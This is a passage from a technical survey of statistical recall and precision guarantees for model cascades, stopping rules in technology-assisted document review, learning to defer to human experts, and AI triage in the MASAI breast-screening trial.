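The proof compares the pool with a second one that is identical except that its n⁺ lowest-scoring items are all positive. These items make up at least half of the second pool's positives, so a threshold that excludes them misses the recall target. Each draw picks one of them with probability at most n⁺/n, so a sample of k items often contains none. When it contains none, the method has the same evidence for both pools and must choose the same threshold. To meet the recall target reliably on the second pool, it therefore has to return nearly every item in the first.

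On ImageNet, where one photograph in a thousand is positive, a method with 400 labels and δ at 0.10 has at least a 57 per cent chance of doing no better than returning every photograph. The strict version of BARGAIN did no better in practice, with a precision of 0.1 per cent. The formula stops ruling out good results at about 2,300 labels for ImageNet and 660 for Abt-Buy, but that many may not be enough. HUMO avoids the problem by assuming monotonicity, which rules out the second pool.

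BARGAIN offers a weaker guarantee instead. The user sets a minimum density of positives, 2 per cent in the experiments, and BARGAIN excludes the range of low scores where positives are sparser than that. It starts at a score of 0.5 and samples from the 150 or so items just above it. If the test confirms that fewer than 2 per cent are positive, BARGAIN moves halfway towards 1 and repeats the test. This search uses half of the labels, and the other half are used to choose a threshold among the remaining items. On ImageNet, this raised precision from 0.1 per cent to 98 per cent.

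The weaker guarantee doesn't cover positives scattered among the low scores. Suppose 300 of Abt-Buy's 1,085 matches were spread over 300,000 low-scoring pairs, or one in a thousand. The recall target would apply only to the other 785, so a guaranteed recall of 0.90 could be a true recall of 0.65. The real datasets had few such positives, and BARGAIN still met its full recall target with the minimum density set at 2 per cent. On OntoNotes, it began to miss the target too often at 5 per cent or more. A user with a new pool couldn't tell which setting was safe without searching the low-scoring items for positives.

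### Cascades with two thresholds

More recent systems bring back the three zones to meet both targets without checking everything they return. One of them, LOTUS, runs language-model queries on tables of text. According to *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026), LOTUS uses SUPG's methods to set two thresholds on the proxy's scores and sends the items between them to a large model.

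*Featurized-Decomposition Join* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested LOTUS and BARGAIN with a recall target of 0.90 and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent. LOTUS missed the target in every run, with an average recall of 0.754, while BARGAIN missed it in 9 per cent of runs. SUPG failed far less often on its own unaltered datasets than LOTUS did in this test, so the normal approximation probably does not fully explain LOTUS's failures.

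The paper is about semantic joins, which pair records from two tables according to a condition written in ordinary language. Examples include entity resolution and finding police documents that describe the same incident, a job journalists used to do by hand. The usual machine score for such pairs is the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each document. Police files contain so much irrelevant text that this score is poor, and BARGAIN had to send about 80 per cent of pairs to the large model.

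The paper's own system, FDJ, builds a better filter by having a language model extract features such as the date, the location and the officers' names. It then combines simple comparisons, for instance whether the dates are at most two days apart and the locations are similar. FDJ sets the cutoffs for these comparisons so that the filter meets the recall target. The large model checks every pair that gets through, as in SUPG's method for two targets. If the user accepts a precision below 1, FDJ uses BARGAIN's precision test to find groups of pairs it can accept without checking. FDJ cost about half as much as BARGAIN on average, and a tenth as much on some datasets.

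FDJ's guarantee is stronger than HUMO's in one respect, because δ limits the chance of missing either target, whereas in HUMO each target may fail separately. But FDJ still needs enough positives to estimate recall, and the experiments used 200. In the product dataset, only 616 of some 930,000 pairs are matches. The algorithm specifies a uniform sample, which would need about 300,000 labels to include 200 matches.

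Liskowski and Schmaus's SUPG-IT is for databases that process records in batches. SUPG needs a score for every record before it can start sampling, whereas SUPG-IT can return results after the first batch. In each batch, a large model labels a sample and the system updates both thresholds. Records between the thresholds go to the large model.

Sometimes the upper threshold comes out below the lower one, which usually means that the targets are easy to meet. With both targets at 0.75 in the five-subset example, the highest threshold with enough recall accepts the top two subsets, and the lowest with enough precision accepts the top three. Either threshold meets both targets without any checking. When the targets are hard to meet together, the thresholds move apart and more records go to the large model. Liskowski and Schmaus, however, treat an upper threshold below the lower one as a conflict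 between the targets and replace both thresholds with a single one, which relaxes the targets in proportion.

SUPG-IT's guarantee has several weak points. The method relies on SUPG's normal approximation and leaves the sampling weights out of its precision estimate. It recalculates the thresholds after each batch without a test that accounts for checking the data repeatedly. It also caps the safety margin on recall to save oracle calls, and the cap matters most when the sample is small and the margin should be wide.

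The system nevertheless did well in tests with Llama 3.1-8B as the proxy and Llama 3.3-70B as the oracle. Liskowski and Schmaus tried 289 pairs of targets between 0.55 and 0.95 on each of five datasets, with ten runs per pair. They allowed a 20 per cent chance of missing each target.

| Dataset | Runs that met both targets | Average share sent to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 100% | 41.4% |
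| IMDB | 100% | 54.6% |
| MMLU | 99.4% | 23.6% |
| BoolQ | 98.7% | 14.4% |
| SST-2 | 89.4% | 4.7% |

These averages include many easy targets. A user chooses only one pair of targets, and because the failures were concentrated in certain pairs, that pair could fail more often than average. In the settings that failed, the larger model received only 1.4 per cent of records on average. The failures may be partly due to the single threshold, which leaves no review zone to correct a poor estimate.

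Liskowski and Schmaus also tested GAMCAL, a method that balances errors against cost without guaranteeing any particular precision or recall. To reach an F1 of 0.95 on BoolQ, GAMCAL sent 29 per cent of records to the larger model, compared with 58 per cent for SUPG-IT and 70 per cent for a version of LOTUS's method. The guarantees may account for part of this gap, but GAMCAL also learns to correct the proxy's scores, which a method with targets could do too.

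### Agreement with a model is not truth

In all these systems, precision and recall mean agreement with the oracle. The oracle's answers were human labels in SUPG's tests on ImageNet, OntoNotes and TACRED. They came from an image-recognition model for the street video and from GPT-4o for BARGAIN's four new datasets. FDJ and SUPG-IT also treat a large model's answers as the truth. Their guarantees limit how much quality a user loses by not running the large model on everything, but they don't cover the large model's mistakes.

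The difference can be large. The best pipeline that Karapiperis and colleagues tested on Abt-Buy had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.914. Abt-Buy has 1,097 true matches, so a model with those scores would label about 1,204 pairs as matches, 1,003 of them correctly. Suppose a cascade used this model as its oracle and achieved a precision and recall of 0.95 against the model's labels. The cascade could miss 60 of the oracle's correct matches and add 60 false ones. It would then return 1,204 matches, of which 943 were true, so its true precision would be 0.78 and its true recall 0.86.

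Checking every returned pair with the same model doesn't catch that model's errors. FDJ's precision of 1 means only that the large model labelled every returned pair a match, including the false matches. A proxy and an oracle from the same family, such as the two Llama models, may also make the same mistakes. This makes the proxy look more accurate than it is, so the cascade sends fewer records to the oracle and reports that it has met its targets.

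## Document review: when to stop reading

A company in a lawsuit may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. A medical systematic review, which combines the published studies on a question, begins with a similar search through thousands of abstracts. Reading everything is slow, so many teams use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model ranks the documents and people read from the top until they decide to stop.

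The documents that reviewers read form the review zone, and the unread ones form D−. There is usually no D+ zone, because nobody accepts a document without reading it. If the reviewers make no mistakes, precision is 1 and only recall needs a bound, whereas r-HUMO has to bound both.

### Ranking, reading and retraining

A review often starts with people labelling a random sample of documents. A model trains on these labels and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant. People read and label the top documents in the ranking, perhaps 20 to 200 of them, and the model trains again with the new labels. The aim is to find relevant documents rather than to build a good classifier, so people usually read the highest-ranked documents instead of the ones that would most improve the model.

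Stopping early could save a lot of reading. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated reviews on 81 datasets that people had already fully labelled. In half of the simulations, reading at most 49 per cent of the records was enough to find 99 per cent of the relevant ones. In a live review, however, reviewers don't know when they have reached that point.

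If a collection of 20,000 documents contains 500 relevant ones, and reviewers have found 480 of them after reading 5,000 documents, recall is 0.96. But the reviewers don't know this, because they don't know how many of the 15,000 unread documents are relevant.

### Stopping when relevant documents become scarce

A simple rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 in a row. Even if those 50 were a random sample of what is left, they would show only that at most 5.8 per cent of the unread documents are relevant. In the example, there could still be about 870 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 0.36. After a run of 200, there could still be about 220 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 0.68.

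Other rules use the yield of each batch. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested an industry convention of stopping when a batch of 200 documents contains 20 or fewer relevant ones. People are then reading at least ten documents for each relevant one they find, which may cost more than it is worth. The yield plays the same role as MEP, but r-HUMO uses MEP only to decide where to look next, not when to stop.

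Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that a low yield doesn't guarantee high recall, because recall also depends on how many documents are unread. If 1 per cent of the 15,000 unread documents were relevant, people would have missed 150 and recall would be 0.76. With only 1,500 documents unread, the same 1 per cent would mean 15 missed documents and a recall of 0.97.

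The knee method uses the whole discovery curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. The knee is the point on it farthest from a straight line between its two ends. If people have read s documents, the knee is at document i, and R is the number of relevant documents found by each point, the method calculates

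ρ = (Rᵢ / i) / ((Rₛ − Rᵢ + 1) / (s − i)),

which is roughly the slope before the knee divided by the slope after it. The review stops once s is at least 1,000 and ρ is at least 156 − min(Rₛ, 150). With 50 relevant documents found, the ratio must reach 106, but with 150 or more it only has to reach 6. If the knee in the example is at document 3,000, with 450 found by then, ρ is 0.15/0.0155, or 9.7, and the review stops.

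The knee method is designed for a recall of about 0.7 and has no setting for other targets. It can also stop far too early. Repke and colleagues found that discovery curves often go flat for a while and then rise again, perhaps because the model has reached a new cluster of relevant records.

No stopping rule can exclude this using only the labels of the documents already read, unless it assumes something about the ranking. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Their argument is like the one about BARGAIN's recall guarantee, in that the labels collected so far would be the same even if every unread document were relevant.

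### Sampling the unread documents

People can get a bound without any such assumption by reading a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose they read 300 of the 15,000 and find nothing relevant. If 148 relevant documents remained, a sample of that size would miss them all less than 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, at most 147 therefore remain, and

recall ≥ 480 / (480 + 147) = 0.766.

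To show that recall is at least 0.95, people have to rule out that 26 or more relevant documents were missed, which takes a sample of about 1,630 documents with nothing relevant in it. Only 20 relevant documents actually remain, so the target has been met, but a sample of that size would contain none of them only one time in ten. Usually, people would find at least one and need a larger sample.

Choosing documents more cleverly can't reduce the labelling much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m missed relevant documents among N unread ones takes a number of labels proportional to N/m, even when none of the unread documents is relevant. For the same reason, BARGAIN needs many labels to give a strict recall guarantee when positives are rare.

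Legal teams often treat such a sample as a pass-or-fail test. If it contains a relevant document, they add the sample to the training data, read further down the ranking and later draw a new sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) points out that this repeated testing makes the review more likely to stop because a sample missed the remaining relevant documents by chance.

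### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule lets the sample grow until it settles the question. At some point people stop following the ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. Let A be the number of relevant documents found before this point and N the number still unread. After n random draws, people have found k more relevant documents. If recall is still below the target τ, the N documents must have included at least

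K = (A + k)/τ − A + 1, rounded down,

relevant ones. The rule calculates the probability of finding k or fewer in n draws if there were exactly K. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. When it falls below 5 per cent, the review stops.

In the example, K starts at 26, and the review can stop after about 1,630 draws if none of the documents drawn is relevant. If one is relevant, K rises to 27 and the review needs about 2,460 draws.

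The test is hardest to pass when few documents are relevant. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When people had found 45 of them, recall was above 0.95, but 5,029 documents were unread. Ruling out three or more relevant documents among those, as the test required, would take nearly 3,200 random draws without a relevant one.

The rule tests the hypothesis repeatedly, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen don't prove that the test stays valid when repeated. But in simulations of six scenarios, the rule stopped too early in about the intended 5 per cent of trials.

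A second version of the rule reads in ranked order throughout and treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample. This is cautious as long as the share of relevant documents is no higher among the unread documents than among those just read. That condition is much the same as HUMO's monotonicity assumption.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran each rule 100 times on 21 datasets with a recall target of 0.95. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents saved 41 per cent of the reading on average but missed the target in 39 per cent of runs. The random version of the hypergeometric rule missed the target in 3.3 per cent of runs and saved 15 per cent of the reading. The ranked version missed it in 1 per cent and saved 17 per cent.

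### Fourteen relevant documents

Lewis and colleagues draw the random sample separately from the main review and use only the relevant documents in it. The ranking must not be trained on the sample's labels. People work through the ranking and stop when they have come across a preset number of the sampled relevant documents.

For a recall of 0.80 at 95 per cent confidence, the sample must contain at least 14 relevant documents, and the review must reach all of them. Each of these documents has at most an 80 per cent chance of coming before the point in the ranking where recall first reaches 0.80. The review stops too early only if all 14 come before that point, which has a probability of at most 0.8^14, or 4.4 per cent. With 13 documents, this limit would be 5.5 per cent, which is too high for 95 per cent confidence.

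As in PAC labelling, the proof depends on a single point that the sample doesn't affect, so people can check their progress after every document. The usual practice of stopping when recall in the sample reaches the target doesn't work. With ten relevant documents in the sample and a target of 0.80, the review would stop at the eighth. In a large collection, its true recall would average 0.73, and it would miss the target about 68 per cent of the time.

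A larger sample lets the review stop before it has reached every sampled document:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Intermediate sample sizes can be a poor choice. With 21 relevant documents in the sample, the review still has to reach all 21, so this takes more work than using a sample with 14, and the review probably stops later.

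The smallest sample is often not the cheapest, because the last relevant documents can be very far down the ranking. In tests on news articles by Lewis and colleagues, the highest cost in 100 trials for one category was 14 times as great with 14 sampled documents as with 30. Overshooting the target can also be unwelcome, since a company that must hand over 80 per cent of its relevant documents may not want its opponent to have 90 per cent.

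The same method would work on r-HUMO's pools. For a recall of 0.90 at 90 per cent confidence, the sample needs 22 true matches, which would take about 6,350 random checks on Abt-Buy, compared with the 15,460 or so that r-HUMO used to fit its curve. But the checker would then have to work down the ranking until all 22 had been found, which gives an average recall of about 0.96. r-HUMO checked some 34,000 pairs in its review zone to reach 0.95, so this method would probably need more checks than the 26,126 r-HUMO used in total for a target of 0.90. Its guarantee, however, wouldn't depend on how well a curve fits the match shares.

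### Fifteen rules on 81 datasets

Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping rules in 223 simulated reviews. The datasets had 3,600 records on average, of which about 5 per cent were relevant. The table shows results for five of the rules at a recall target of 0.95. The last column shows how much reading was unnecessary, as a share of the records left when the review reached its target.

| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Unnecessary reading |
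|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Model's probabilities, with a margin (QuantCI) | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Lewis and colleagues' rule | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Curve fitted to the discoveries | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Extrapolation from the first random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |

QuantCI estimates how many unread documents are relevant by adding up the model's predicted probabilities for them. The figure for Lewis and colleagues' rule leaves out the work of drawing the sample. Across the settings tested, the knee method had an average recall of 90 per cent, but recall was 36 per cent or less in a tenth of runs. Stopping after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant records gave an average recall of 34 per cent.

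Repke and colleagues conclude that only the hypergeometric test is safe. They disclose that one of the test's two inventors co-authored their comparison. Their simulations followed the ranking after the first 500 records, so they apparently tested the version of the test without random reading. The safety of that version depends on the ranking.

The comparison may also be unfair to S-CAL, a method that trains on a sample and uses it to estimate the total number of relevant documents. S-CAL missed its target in every run, with an average recall of 26 per cent. Yet Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, found that it reached 98 per cent recall when the target was 70. S-CAL normally selects the documents that people label, and it may have failed because Repke and colleagues applied it to rankings they had already computed.

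The hypergeometric test looks much worse on large collections. Yang and colleagues ran 450 simulated reviews on about 160,000 news articles. With a recall target of 0.90, the ranked version of the test took 17 times as much work as stopping at the best possible point, compared with 2.4 times for the knee method and 3.4 times for QuantCI. These figures include the extra reading needed when a rule stops too early. The knee method is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to limit the work, but it can't support a claim about recall.

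Some reviews may not need a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson studied reviews of diagnostic tests, where the question was whether a test's accuracy was above or below a threshold. Their rule stops the review when the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy no longer includes the threshold. Across 135 such questions about false positive rates, the rule required reading only 15 per cent of the documents. This found 31 per cent of the relevant ones, but the conclusion matched the one from the full evidence 97 per cent of the time. For sensitivity, agreement was 93 per cent. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) similarly weighs the cost of reading another document against the value of what it might add.

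### Language models as first readers

A language model can screen every abstract before people have labelled many, so they read only the ones it accepts. Its recall varies widely between models and reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 found 90 to 100 per cent of the relevant records and cut the reading by 62 to 97 per cent. Qwen 2.5 often cut the reading further but found only 77 to 89 per cent of the relevant records. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 3.3 reached a recall of 67.5 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 80 per cent, too low for either to exclude records on its own. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) found that most models missed many of the 71 relevant studies among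 7,741 abstracts, and that the wording of the prompt affected recall.

Perfect recall in a small test is weak evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that people finally selected, and 96 that they didn't. By the same arithmetic as Lewis and colleagues' rule, finding 13 out of 13 gives 95 per cent confidence only that recall on similar studies is at least 79 per cent.

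Screening software doesn't necessarily show users how many relevant records they are missing. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool with a slider for the model's inclusion threshold, which previews how many records each setting would include and exclude. Users would still have to read a sample of the excluded records to learn how many are relevant. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* reports that 57 of 96 published reviews that excluded records automatically didn't specify a stopping criterion.

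In legal work, a language model may also decide which documents to hand over, so precision becomes uncertain again. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. The firm had reported 88 per cent recall for a generative AI tool and 64 per cent for an older review process based on active learning. But contract lawyers had read the documents in the older process and rejected many that an expert later judged relevant, while nobody had filtered the AI tool's choices. With the lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 64 per cent for the older process and 59.5 per cent for the AI tool.

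Without the filter, the older process had a recall of 97 per cent and the AI tool 88 per cent. But the older process selected 34,409 documents, or 76 per cent of the collection. The AI tool's precision was 29 per cent by the expert's labels, which implies that it selected only about 22 per cent of the collection. After training on 2,000 documents labelled by the contract lawyers, S-CAL, which Cormack and Grossman developed, did about as well as the AI tool.

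## Deferral to an expert, and AI triage in breast screening

Most of the schemes described so far work on a pool that is complete before anyone starts checking. A hospital receives new cases continuously, and each needs an answer soon after it arrives. The system can't rank a case against ones that haven't arrived yet, so it can only compare the case's score with a threshold chosen in advance, then let the machine answer or defer to a person.

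### A price on the person's time

The classic rule for when to defer comes from C. K. Chow, who set it out in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the approach. If a machine error carries a loss of 1 and deferring a case carries a fixed loss of c, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. A machine that is right with probability p has an average loss of 1 − p when it answers, which is less than the loss from deferring if 1 − p is below c.

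Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and a person's time costs $2 per case. Then c is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.90. At a confidence of 0.95, the average loss from using the machine's answer is $1, so the machine keeps the case. At 0.85, the average loss would be $3, so the case goes to the person.

The machine's confidence has to match how often it is right. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.95, those cases lose $4 each and should have gone to the person. The rule also needs a price for a mistake and a price for handing a case to the person, and these can be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. It isn't obvious how many needless handovers are as bad as one mistake.

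### A limit on the error rate

Selective classification sets a limit on the error rate instead of using penalties. The model answers some cases and abstains on the rest, and the error rate among its answers is called the selective risk. Lowering the confidence threshold increases coverage, the share of cases answered, and usually increases risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

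*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A user can set the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. The second suits a team with a fixed number of staff. If the staff can handle only a fifth of the cases, coverage must be at least 80 per cent, whatever the error rate.

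*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses language-model agents to extract facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers, then uses the curve to decide which facts people should check. It sets stricter thresholds for a battery's chemistry and capacity than for minor descriptive fields. But it takes these thresholds directly from the observed curve, without allowing for sampling error.

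Geifman and El-Yaniv make that allowance. Their method sorts m labelled cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If n cases lie above the threshold and the model got e of them wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is the value of b that solves

sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, δ is the permitted chance of failure and k is the number of thresholds the method will try. If the bound is below the limit, the method tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halving the range each time takes about log₂ m steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases. With a limit of 1 per cent and δ at 0.001, a threshold with no errors above it needs 943 cases to pass, compared with 688 if the method tried only one threshold.

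The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a network that was right 93.5 per cent of the time. It used about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to measure the result.

| Error limit | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The proof has a gap. It divides δ as if the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance, but each one depends on how the previous ones performed on the same sample, so the chance of failure could be somewhat higher than 0.1 per cent.

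The guarantee for PAC labelling, described in the section on auto-labelling, covers one fixed dataset. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers future cases, so it also requires that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Cases that are hard for the person too

A confidence threshold sends the machine's hardest cases to a person, even if the person does worse on them. Suppose a hospital receives 3,000 chest X-rays of three kinds. The doctor does well on patients who have had surgery because their notes, which the machine doesn't have, describe the operation.

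| Kind of X-ray | Number | Machine is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| Blurred | 1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Earlier surgery | 1,000 | 80% | 96% |

If the machine's confidence equals its accuracy on each kind and the prices are the same as before, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Cases for the doctor | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
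| Machine answers everything | 0 | 520 | $10,400 |
| Doctor answers everything | 3,000 | 490 | $15,800 |
| Doctor answers below 0.90 confidence | 2,000 | 460 | $13,200 |
| Doctor answers only surgery cases | 1,000 | 360 | $9,200 |

Using the 0.90 threshold costs more than having no doctor. The threshold is based on a cost of $2 per deferral, but the doctor gets 40 per cent of the blurred X-rays wrong. Deferring a blurred X-ray therefore costs $10, while leaving it to the machine costs only $6 in errors.

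Learning to defer takes account of the person's errors. Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and machines, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). Mozannar and Sontag prove that the fewest errors come from deferring a case x when

P(machine's best label is right | x) ≤ P(person is right | x).

If the person charges a fee, as in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking is worthwhile only when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. For the surgery cases, the doctor reduces the error rate by 16 percentage points, which is worth $3.20, more than the $2 fee.

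*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) raises the question of how a person could beat a model that knew the true probability of every label. Mozannar and Sontag answer that the person may have information the model lacks, such as medical notes that privacy rules keep out of its data. A better model of the X-ray image alone wouldn't remove that advantage. A person can also do better because most real models don't match the true probabilities.

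### Training the machine for the cases it keeps

The simplest way to apply the rule is to train a classifier as usual, estimate separately how often the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a model's limited capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. No line works for both groups, so a classifier trained on everyone does badly on both. Training it only on the smaller group would work better, because the expert can handle the larger one.

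Suppose the larger group has 600 cases and the smaller one has 400. A classifier trained on all of them is right 70 per cent of the time in each group. The expert takes the larger group, and the machine makes 120 errors on the smaller group's cases. If training on the smaller group alone raised the machine's accuracy there to 95 per cent, it would make 20 errors.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more label. The model gives each label a score s, and the scores, including the one for deferring, add up to one. The training penalty for a case is

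−ln s(true label) − r · ln s(defer),

where r is 1 if the expert labelled the case correctly and 0 if not. The expert's mistakes therefore leave only the ordinary penalty, which pushes the model to learn those cases itself.

If q is the probability that the expert is right, the ideal scores are P(label)/(1 + q) for each label and q/(1 + q) for deferring. For a blurred X-ray, the machine's best label scores 0.44 and deferring scores 0.38, so the machine answers. For a surgery case, the scores are 0.41 and 0.49, so the machine defers to the doctor.

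The proof that training leads to these scores assumes a model flexible enough to represent them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this kind of loss lacks realizable H-consistency, which means that minimising it might not find a model that makes the combined system perfect, even if one of the chosen type exists. This is a problem because joint training is most useful for models of limited capacity.

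### More experts, fees and changing availability

Work from 2025 and 2026 is closer to real workplaces, where several experts have different strengths and not all of them are available. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) mentions research on training records that lack some of the experts' answers and on sharing out the workload. If the doctor in the example had time for only 500 cases, all of them should come from the surgery group, where each case the doctor handles prevents the most errors.

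*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that learns which expert to ask as cases arrive. One test used noisy photographs in ten categories and simulated three experts by adding errors to real human labels, so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four categories. The penalty for asking an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake. The experts the method chose were right substantially more often than those chosen by competing methods.

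In the usual version of learning to defer, the system has to use the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* instead lets the system correct an answer after requesting it, which helps if, for example, an expert's estimates are always a little too high. The paper also points out that if the true outcomes become known anyway, the system can always check its own prediction, but it sees an expert's answer only when it requests one. It may therefore have to keep consulting an expert who did badly at first to detect any improvement.

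### One radiologist or two

The evidence on AI triage in breast screening comes from patients rather than stored test data. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether programmes could use a machine score to choose which mammograms need only one reader.

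*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologists had instructions to call back women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

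A person therefore read every mammogram, so the machine never cleared a woman by itself. The system estimated the risk of cancer, whereas learning to defer would estimate the risk that the first radiologist was wrong. The two risks are probably correlated to some extent, because a radiologist can miss a cancer only when there is one.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) gives a breakdown by score from a safety analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group.

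| Risk score | Women | Cancers detected | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader saw 7 per cent of the mammograms, which contained 85 per cent of the detected cancers. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, the remaining work would have fallen by another two-thirds, but six of the 244 cancers would have been missed. Some of those women might have reported symptoms anyway, and the table can't include cancers that the radiologist missed.

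### Fewer readings and more cancers

The table below gives the results for all the women in the trial. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), for which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after screening failed to detect it.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
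|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. This saves about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume. Screening with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent) and produced only seven more false positives. Precision among the women called back rose from 25.5 to 30.5 per cent.

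The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers, and its standard allowed an increase of at most 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI support therefore narrowly met the standard, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity may be less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference of 11, while screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group. With as many interval cancers as the standard group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from detecting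 cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years.

The additional cancers probably include dangerous ones caught early, and may include some that would never have caused harm. Most of them were small and invasive, and the number of lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is encouraging. Later screening rounds should help to show how many were dangerous, because catching those early ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

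The trial also tested the scores, the marks, the instruction about the top 1 per cent and the single reading together, so its results can't separate their effects. The marks and scores probably influenced the radiologists as well, for better or worse.

Other trials have used AI differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the detection rate was 4 per cent higher, and a Korean study in which AI supported a single reader and the rate was 14 per cent higher. The review calculates an average across these two and MASAI but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial in which the AI deferred to a better test, MRI, rather than to another reader. The AI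 picked out women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk was high, and those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure".

### What a bound covers and what a trial covers

A bound like r-HUMO's can guarantee a recall of 0.95 on one pool, but it assumes the checker's answers are correct. Under the same assumption, standard double reading would have a recall of 100 per cent, because two people read every mammogram, but two years of follow-up showed a recall of 73.8 per cent.

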